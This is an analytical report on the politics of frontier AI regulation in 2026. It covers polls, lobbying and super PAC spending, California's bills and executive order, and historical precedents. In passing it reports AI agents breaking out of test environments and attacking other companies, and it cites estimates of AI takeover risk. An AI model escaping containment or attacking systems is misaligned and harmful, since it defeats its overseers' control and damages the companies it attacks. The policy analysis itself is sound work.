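The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, while 8% said "too much" and 22% said about the right amount. Majorities of Democrats (80%), independents (61%) and Republicans (58%) chose "too little". Although Navigator Research is a progressive polling project, its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives similar figures for October, with 66% wanting more regulation and 12% wanting less.

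A June survey of 2,585 people for The Center Square, a news service, found much less support, with 45% of registered voters saying there was too little regulation (Columbia Gorge News, 2026). Another 23% thought the amount was about right and 13% thought there was too much. The remaining 19% chose none of these answers, compared with about 1% in the Annenberg poll. Among those who did choose one, 56% said "too little" in the Center Square poll and 69% in the Annenberg poll, so part of the gap arises because a smaller share of Center Square respondents chose an answer.

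Americans are also uneasy about the pace of AI development. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought it too fast and 8% too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

Older British and European surveys also suggest public support for regulation. For a study published in 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in the UK. Of these, 72% said laws regulating AI would make them more comfortable with it, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful product. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of people in the EU agreed that AI at work needs careful management. This is weak evidence of support for rules on frontier models, because few people would oppose careful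 management.

The American poll questions are also broad, so a legislator could satisfy many of the 68% with a law on chatbots for children that never mentions catastrophic risk. The polls don't settle who should regulate, either. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% the states, while a third were unsure. Companies can cite this in favour of a national rule, but people who want Washington to lead may not want it to block state laws.

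### How much they care

Support for a policy puts little pressure on legislators if voters care more about other things. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In October, 21% included AI, three times the share in December 2025, but 61% included inflation and 41% healthcare.

Few people name AI when asked for a single most important issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. It also cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the main issue deciding their vote, while 22% named the economy, the most common answer. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy.

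A small group can still matter in a close race. If 1% of voters switched candidates because of AI, all in the same direction, they could wipe out a two-point lead, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. Brad Carson, who leads the safety-minded campaign network Public First, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI with gun control and abortion, which have seldom been most voters' main concern but have swung elections.

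Neither party has much of an advantage on AI, however. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician who does nothing about frontier safety is therefore unlikely to lose many votes to the other party.

### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group often defeats a much larger one. Each member of a small group has enough at stake to pay for a campaign. In a large group, each person gains only a little and benefits whether or not they help, so most leave the work to others.

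Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $200 million a year each, or $1 billion in total, and give the American public protection worth $3 billion a year. If an $8 million campaign cut the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points, it would be worth $10 million to each developer in the first year alone, so a single company would have reason to pay for all of it. An equally effective campaign for the rule would be worth $150 million to the public, but only about 44 cents to each of 340 million Americans.

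Olson's argument also helps explain why data centres have provoked more action than frontier models. People who live near a proposed site bear a large share of the noise and the strain on local water and power, and they can organise with their neighbours. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while demand for AI regulation hardly changed. Heavy users of AI in the survey were as opposed as light users.

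Preventing a disaster also brings politicians little reward. Suppose a law would halve a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. The chance that it prevents one is about 1% during a representative's two-year term and about 3% during a senator's six-year term. Even if the law did prevent a catastrophe, nobody would know. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found a similar pattern with natural disasters. American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although the paper estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

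But voters can appreciate prevention when they see the disaster happen elsewhere. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide. After the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, President Kennedy honoured her and Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962. A serious AI accident in another country might have a similar effect.

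### Developers who ask for rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can keep out their competitors, and that regulators tend to come to serve the companies they regulate. This is known as regulatory capture. Licensing frontier models would fit Stigler's theory well because it would favour established developers. The state laws passed so far fit it less well because their heaviest duties fall on the largest companies and spare most newcomers.

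Stigler's and Olson's theories are most useful when an industry agrees on what it wants, and AI companies do not agree. The industry is also not always the main obstacle. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. President Trump responded by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. At least in public, he was more hostile to regulation than the companies it would have covered.

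A company gives up little by asking for regulation in general, so its position on a specific proposal is better evidence of what it wants. Anthropic's leaked draft would have made a dangerous model harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. This difference could reflect self-interest or a sincere belief that a judge should decide whether to block a model. A developer can also have both motives, since an accident at a careless rival could lead to harsh rules for the whole industry.

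### Lobbying and campaign money

According to federal disclosures, OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, including tax and privacy, and the disclosures do not show how much was spent on AI.

Election spending is easier to trace. Much of it goes through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's revenue alone was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, or about $90 million a day, so the industry could easily have spent far more.

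*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a strategy that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. A group raises a very large fund and uses it to punish candidates who support rules it dislikes and to help friendly candidates in both parties. If the strategy works, legislators may drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target, and the group saves its money. The industry network Leading the Future adopted this approach in August 2025, and Public First formed some months later to oppose it.

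| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself |
| New York's 12th District primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

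Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network's super PACs. Sledge notes that Anthropic has given the nonprofit money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. That condition matters less if the donation frees the network to spend more of other donors' money on campaigns.

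By June, safety-minded groups had spent nearly $28 million and industry groups $22 million (Fortune, 2026). This seems at first to contradict Olson's theory, but Olson recognised that one member with a large enough stake may pay for a whole group. The drawback is that the safety movement relies heavily on a company that the rules would regulate.

The campaign against Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, tested whether the AI industry could use money to punish a supporter of regulation. He lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent without electing someone who disagreed with him. Bores also had more AI money on his side than against him, which makes it hard to blame his defeat on the industry's spending.

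Both networks did well in other primaries. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Every candidate backed by Public First except Bores had won. Either network could have built its record by choosing likely winners, even if its money changed nothing.

### What happened in November

The industry's groups became much more cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

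Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

The election results are weaker evidence about AI than that suggests. Stan cites Fortune's finding that most Republicans supported by either network lost in the closest races. If Republicans lost whether they had safety money or industry money, the national swing to the Democrats is a more likely cause than AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

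Other analysts think AI had a larger effect on the midterms. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The polls do not rule this out, because someone angry about an electricity bill may tell a pollster that the main issue is the economy. Democratic strategists evidently thought the subject would help, since their suggested messages mentioned AI or data centres in almost half of the key battleground races.

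The elections may still change how legislators behave. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less and thinks a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act could pass early in 2027. With 56 Democratic senators, which looked possible the morning after the vote, ending debate would take four Republican votes and overriding a veto would take 11.

### The stake in the boom

Governments also have an economic reason to avoid upsetting the industry. Anthropic's shares went on sale in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That is about 40 times the company's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026, when it lost $80.7 billion. Investors are paying for expected growth, so a rule that made this growth less likely could lower the share price immediately, and a 10% fall would cost shareholders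 $130 billion.

*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported that technology shares fell after the elections on fears that Democratic victories would slow the construction of data centres. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity. Construction adds to economic growth while it lasts, although money spent on imported chips does not. A government that stopped construction would probably face slower growth before the next election, and owners of technology shares would see their savings fall.

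This makes governments more willing to accept a small chance of disaster, but it is a better argument against stopping data centres than against most safety rules. Incident reports and yearly audits would cost a large developer little compared with its revenue. A power to block models or a cap on AI research could affect the growth investors expect. A serious accident could too, so a government that wants the boom to continue has its own reason to want developers to be careful.

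### Honest reasons to hesitate

Some legislators hold back because they think a strict law would do more harm than good. They worry about losing jobs, companies or access to products. In 2024 Meta withheld an advanced version of its Llama model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Legislators in a large market can take this risk more easily, because a developer gives up more by leaving. A developer also can't avoid the law by moving its offices if it covers everyone who sells there. National governments also worry about being overtaken by China.

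Legislators also disagree about how dangerous AI is. In a poll cited by Hashim and colleagues in September, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A representative who has read the evidence and finds Kapoor and Narayanan more convincing than Casper may reasonably vote against the regulation those people want.

Many voters share the doubts about regulators. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. If 68% also think the government has done too little, at least 35% must hold both opinions, assuming that the two surveys describe the same public. These opinions can be consistent, since people may want rules but not want this administration to run them, and Democrats are now more distrustful than Republicans.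 Navigator found that 48% put independent experts among the three groups they would most trust to regulate AI, compared with 33% for a new federal agency. This favours outside verifiers, provided they are independent of the companies.

Finally, some civil-society groups want legislators to deal with present harms first. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models objected to a widely signed call for a pause in AI development. They argued that it focused on hypothetical dangers while companies were already exploiting workers, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. Victims of such harms can testify now. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors.

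A legislature can address both kinds of harm, but committee time is limited and a bill on one can set back efforts against the other. For example, a group that campaigns for children's safety has good reason to oppose a frontier bill that would also override state chatbot rules. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to divide over AI now that they have to choose a policy. Pausing a data centre or protecting children from a chatbot would give them something to show voters by 2028, while a rule against catastrophic risk probably would not.

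## Is political will the main bottleneck?

Lack of political will is probably the main obstacle to a first layer of binding rules, such as wider incident reporting and outside audits, because legislators already know how to write them. It explains much less about why there are no strict safety limits, which would depend on tests that nobody has developed yet.

### The claim at its strongest

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that good measures already exist but governments fail to impose them because most of the people who make and enforce policy do not believe there is a serious problem. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is fairly cheap and which experts have long recommended. The White House's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but the United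 States still did not require it.

The essay also cites ratings of companies' risk management by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that adopted every good practice that any rated company already uses would score 59%. Anthropic could therefore gain 24 points by copying others, but the remaining 41 would require practices that none of the rated companies uses. Some of those practices may be well known but expensive, and others may not exist.

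Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has estimated how much more political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45% if the world continued roughly as it was, and 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He later raised the second figure to about 19%, which is still 58% lower than the first. These are one person's tentative guesses. Part of the reduction comes from giving technical safety work more time, so the estimates are not evidence that research matters less.

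The essay defines political will broadly, as a series of stages in which policymakers hear about the problem, become convinced, push for action, and finally push for it even when doing so harms their own interests. By its count, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, and roughly three had reached the last stage. Only that stage is political will in the ordinary sense. The essay also counts senators who have never heard the argument, or who heard it and disagreed, as lacking will, which makes it easier to confirm the claim that political will is the main bottleneck. The essay's author runs an organisation that lobbies policymakers, and asks readers to discount the argument accordingly.

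Yoshua Bengio holds a more qualified version of this view. He thinks governments are failing to act, but also that important knowledge is missing. In February he said that AI was advancing much faster than ways to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. In September he told the UN Security Council that the race between developers was "the product of choices" and that governments should license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He also said that the companies offered "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

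In his executive order of 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom blamed the lack of federal action on "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders". He is likely to run for president in 2028, so he has an interest in that explanation. An AFP report in The Korea Times that month, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), described political will as uneven. President Trump had dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes", while the European Commission's president was inviting the largest laboratories to talks on slowing down.

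If political will is the main bottleneck, workable regulatory designs should already exist but not be in use, and governments should adopt them when public attention rises, without needing a technical discovery first. Governments that want the rules should also be able to make them work. The claim cannot be tested if every failed bill counts as proof of weak political will.

### California's three attempts

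California allows an unusually good comparison because it had the same governor from 2024 to 2026, and one state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both main bills.

His first, S.B. 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers intended to train a covered model. Bengio was a vocal supporter, as CSIS notes, and so was his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill.

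Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, he objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and said that a California-only approach might be justified. Taken at face value, his objections were about the bill's design and the evidence for it. Industry had also lobbied hard against the bill, and the message cannot show how much that influenced his decision.

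A year later, he signed the narrower S.B. 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic supported it, and an earlier version had passed the state Senate 37–0. Legislators still weakened it to answer its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

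| Measure | S.B. 1047 (vetoed 2024) | S.B. 53 (signed 2025) | Executive order of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Absent | Asks for advice on requiring it |
| Outside audits | Required | Planned from 2030, then dropped | Asks for advice on placing auditors inside laboratories |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Absent | Not mentioned |
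| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, mostly for incidents that cause harm | Asks for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million | Not mentioned |

A CSIS analysis covering the period to June 2026 said the "kill switch" shutdown requirement had "lost traction". None of the newer state bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contained one. Three months later, Newsom revived the idea. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes Newsom's change of position to growing public alarm after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other companies.

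The definition of a reportable incident in S.B. 53 is the best evidence that political will was missing. Legislators did not need new science to write a broad definition, because they already had one in an earlier draft, but they limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. AI agents then carried out break-ins that injured nobody. The law did not cover these break-ins, and Newsom asked officials how to include such cases.

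Newsom's own motives are less clear from this comparison. Public attention rose after the incidents, and AI executives were by then calling for a slowdown, which made it politically safer to regulate them. But the evidence of danger also grew, and Newsom had asked for evidence in 2024. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that he lacked will in 2024 or lacked evidence. If he had a 90% chance of reversing himself after the incidents in the first case and an 80% chance in the second, his reversal should raise that person's confidence that he had lacked will only from 50% to 53%.

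Newsom's reversal also created no duties for developers. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that the order did not yet require a shutoff. The order asked officials to advise on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of each measure, and five days later Newsom named outside experts to help (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). He was willing to act before he knew whether a kill switch would work. The shutdown power and safety standards that the state proposed in November are not law either, and whether legislators pass them will be the real test of political will.

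Congress saw the same incidents and passed nothing, even though, as ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported, the industry itself was urgently warning of harm. Trump's opposition fits the political-will explanation, but the senators' dispute over who should test models fits it less well, because people who want a law can still disagree about its contents.

### Drugs, aircraft and the ozone layer

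The American drug law of 1962 is the closest historical match for the claim that political will is the main bottleneck. Senator Estes Kefauver started hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, but a Senate committee had badly weakened it by June 1962. In July, The Washington Post reported how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. The scandal supplied the missing votes, and President Kennedy signed a stronger law on 10 October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective. They knew how to produce the proof because researchers had been running controlled trials since the 1940s.

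But the law was an odd response to the scandal. Thalidomide was unsafe, and Kelsey had blocked it under the 1938 law. The main new requirement concerned effectiveness. Officials also lacked the capacity to apply the new law quickly. The Food and Drug Administration had to review about 3,400 products already on the market, brought in the National Academy of Sciences to help in 1966, and still had not finished in 1984. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half. Other researchers dispute how much of the decline the law caused.

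In aviation, the solution was also available before the disaster. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Radar had existed since before the Second World War, but pilots in much of American airspace still relied on seeing each other. Congress mainly had to pay for equipment and give one agency authority over both civilian and military traffic. It created the Federal Aviation Agency in August 1958, after two more collisions that spring. The industry had its own reason to accept regulation, since fear of flying reduced ticket sales, and it had supported the first federal air safety law, in 1926, for much the same reason.

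Countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol without a disaster on that scale. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and countries signed the treaty in September 1987, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them. The original treaty required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990, with substitutes on the way, they agreed to phase them out completely.

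All three cases had an affordable way to comply, or at least a credible promise of one. With climate change, by contrast, the alternatives to fossil fuels were expensive for decades, and global emissions kept rising after governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Scientific evidence alone was not enough in the ozone case, where 13 years passed between the warning and the treaty. A disaster was not always necessary, and neither was industry's consent, since drug companies fought Kefauver's bill.

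AI developers can already afford to report incidents and pay auditors, but they cannot yet reliably demonstrate that a very capable model will stay under control. Three well-known successes suggest that a surge of political will can get rules requiring reporting and audits adopted much more easily than rules requiring such a demonstration, though these successes are a small and favourable sample.

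### What more will would not fix

Bengio wants developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. In July he warned that traditional safety testing might no longer be enough, according to GZERO Media's *Yoshua Bengio*. If he is right about both, a licensing authority would have to refuse the most capable models or approve them on weak evidence. A government with enough political will could refuse them, but in practice this would be a moratorium, which many supporters of regulation do not want.

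A shortage of skilled officials is easier to fix. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its US counterpart in 2024. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 people in 2025, many of them working on other parts of the AI Act. By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000 staff and a budget of roughly $1 billion.

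Frontier AI would not need an agency that large at first. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months. Doing the same twice a year at ten developers would take 480 person-months a year, or 40 people working full time. Finding 40 people with the right skills would be hard, but paying them would be a tiny expense for a national government. Britain built its institute from almost nothing in about two years after ministers decided to fund it in 2023.

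A government can pass a law and hire staff to enforce it, yet still lack the political will to fine a powerful company that breaks it. The CeSIA essay argues that even plain violations of the AI Act could go without meaningful penalties, citing weak enforcement of the EU's social media law.

Constitutional limits matter most in the United States, where even a determined state cannot stop Congress from overriding its laws. State rules face less of an obstacle while Congress does nothing. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The ruling makes it harder to argue that a state safety law is invalid just because it affects companies elsewhere. Britain has no such barrier, since a government with a majority in Parliament can pass almost any law.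 It still has no law on frontier AI, so constitutional limits cannot be the general explanation for the absence of such laws.

CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it compared called for safety plans, risk assessments and security measures, but that they differed on which models and harms to cover. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, thinks industry's own warnings should have ended the debate over whether government needs to act. But she sees Congress as unprepared and wants a bipartisan commission to work out what government should do. She wants some steps taken without waiting for the commission, such as requiring independent reviewers inside the companies.

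### Acting in a hurry

Baird cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent for building consensus quickly, but it took about 20 months to report, which is a long time in AI development. The Patriot Act became law much faster, 45 days after the attacks. The government later used one of its provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the provision did not authorise this. A rushed law on AI could similarly give officials broad powers that have little to do with the original emergency.

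Legislators can reduce this risk by preparing before a crisis. Kefauver's bill was ready when the thalidomide story broke, and California had S.B. 1047 to return to in 2026. The CeSIA essay argues against simply waiting for a disaster, because an accident leads to useful regulation only if people already understand what it means and have a proposal to support.

Bengio has said that some worried computer scientists hope for a "Goldilocks accident", large enough to wake people up without doing too much damage, Hampson reports in *Yoshua Bengio*. He fears that people will instead get used to gradually worsening problems. The break-ins of 2026 came close to such an accident. They changed the debate in California within weeks but did not lead to a federal law.

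### What each measure lacks

The table sorts the main proposals by what a government would need in order to adopt them and make them work.

| What is missing | Measures |
|---|---|
| Mainly a decision | Reporting stolen weights and break-ins by AI agents even if nobody is hurt; protecting all employees and contractors who report a danger; announcing very large training runs; tying fines to revenue; screening orders for synthetic DNA |
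| A decision, staff and money | Yearly audits of whether developers follow their own frameworks; examiners inside companies; tests for known dangers such as cyberattack skills; security standards for model weights; a way to shut down every copy a developer controls |
| A decision and new knowledge | Reliable enforcement of a numerical limit on risk; proof that a highly capable model would not try to escape control; a well-chosen cap on AI that improves AI; inspections that could find small or disguised training runs |

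Some measures belong in more than one row. A legislature could set a numerical limit on risk now, but nobody could reliably tell whether a model met it. Engineers know how to shut down a model on a company's own computers, but not how to find copies that have escaped. Ordinary security standards would stop many thieves, though protecting model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service may require methods that developers have not yet worked out.

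The White House commitment of September 2026 shows that some of these measures are close to becoming law. Six leading companies accepted independent audits in principle, but *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the accord lets them define the scope of their own oversight. Congress could set that scope itself and make the audits compulsory without any scientific breakthrough.

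Adopting the simpler measures would also help with the harder ones, much as Casper and co-authors hoped when they proposed starting with rules that produce evidence. If developers had to report every serious escape or break-in, researchers could start to estimate how often these happen. No one can enforce a limit on risk without that estimate. Examiners inside the companies could find out which tests predict how models behave in real use.
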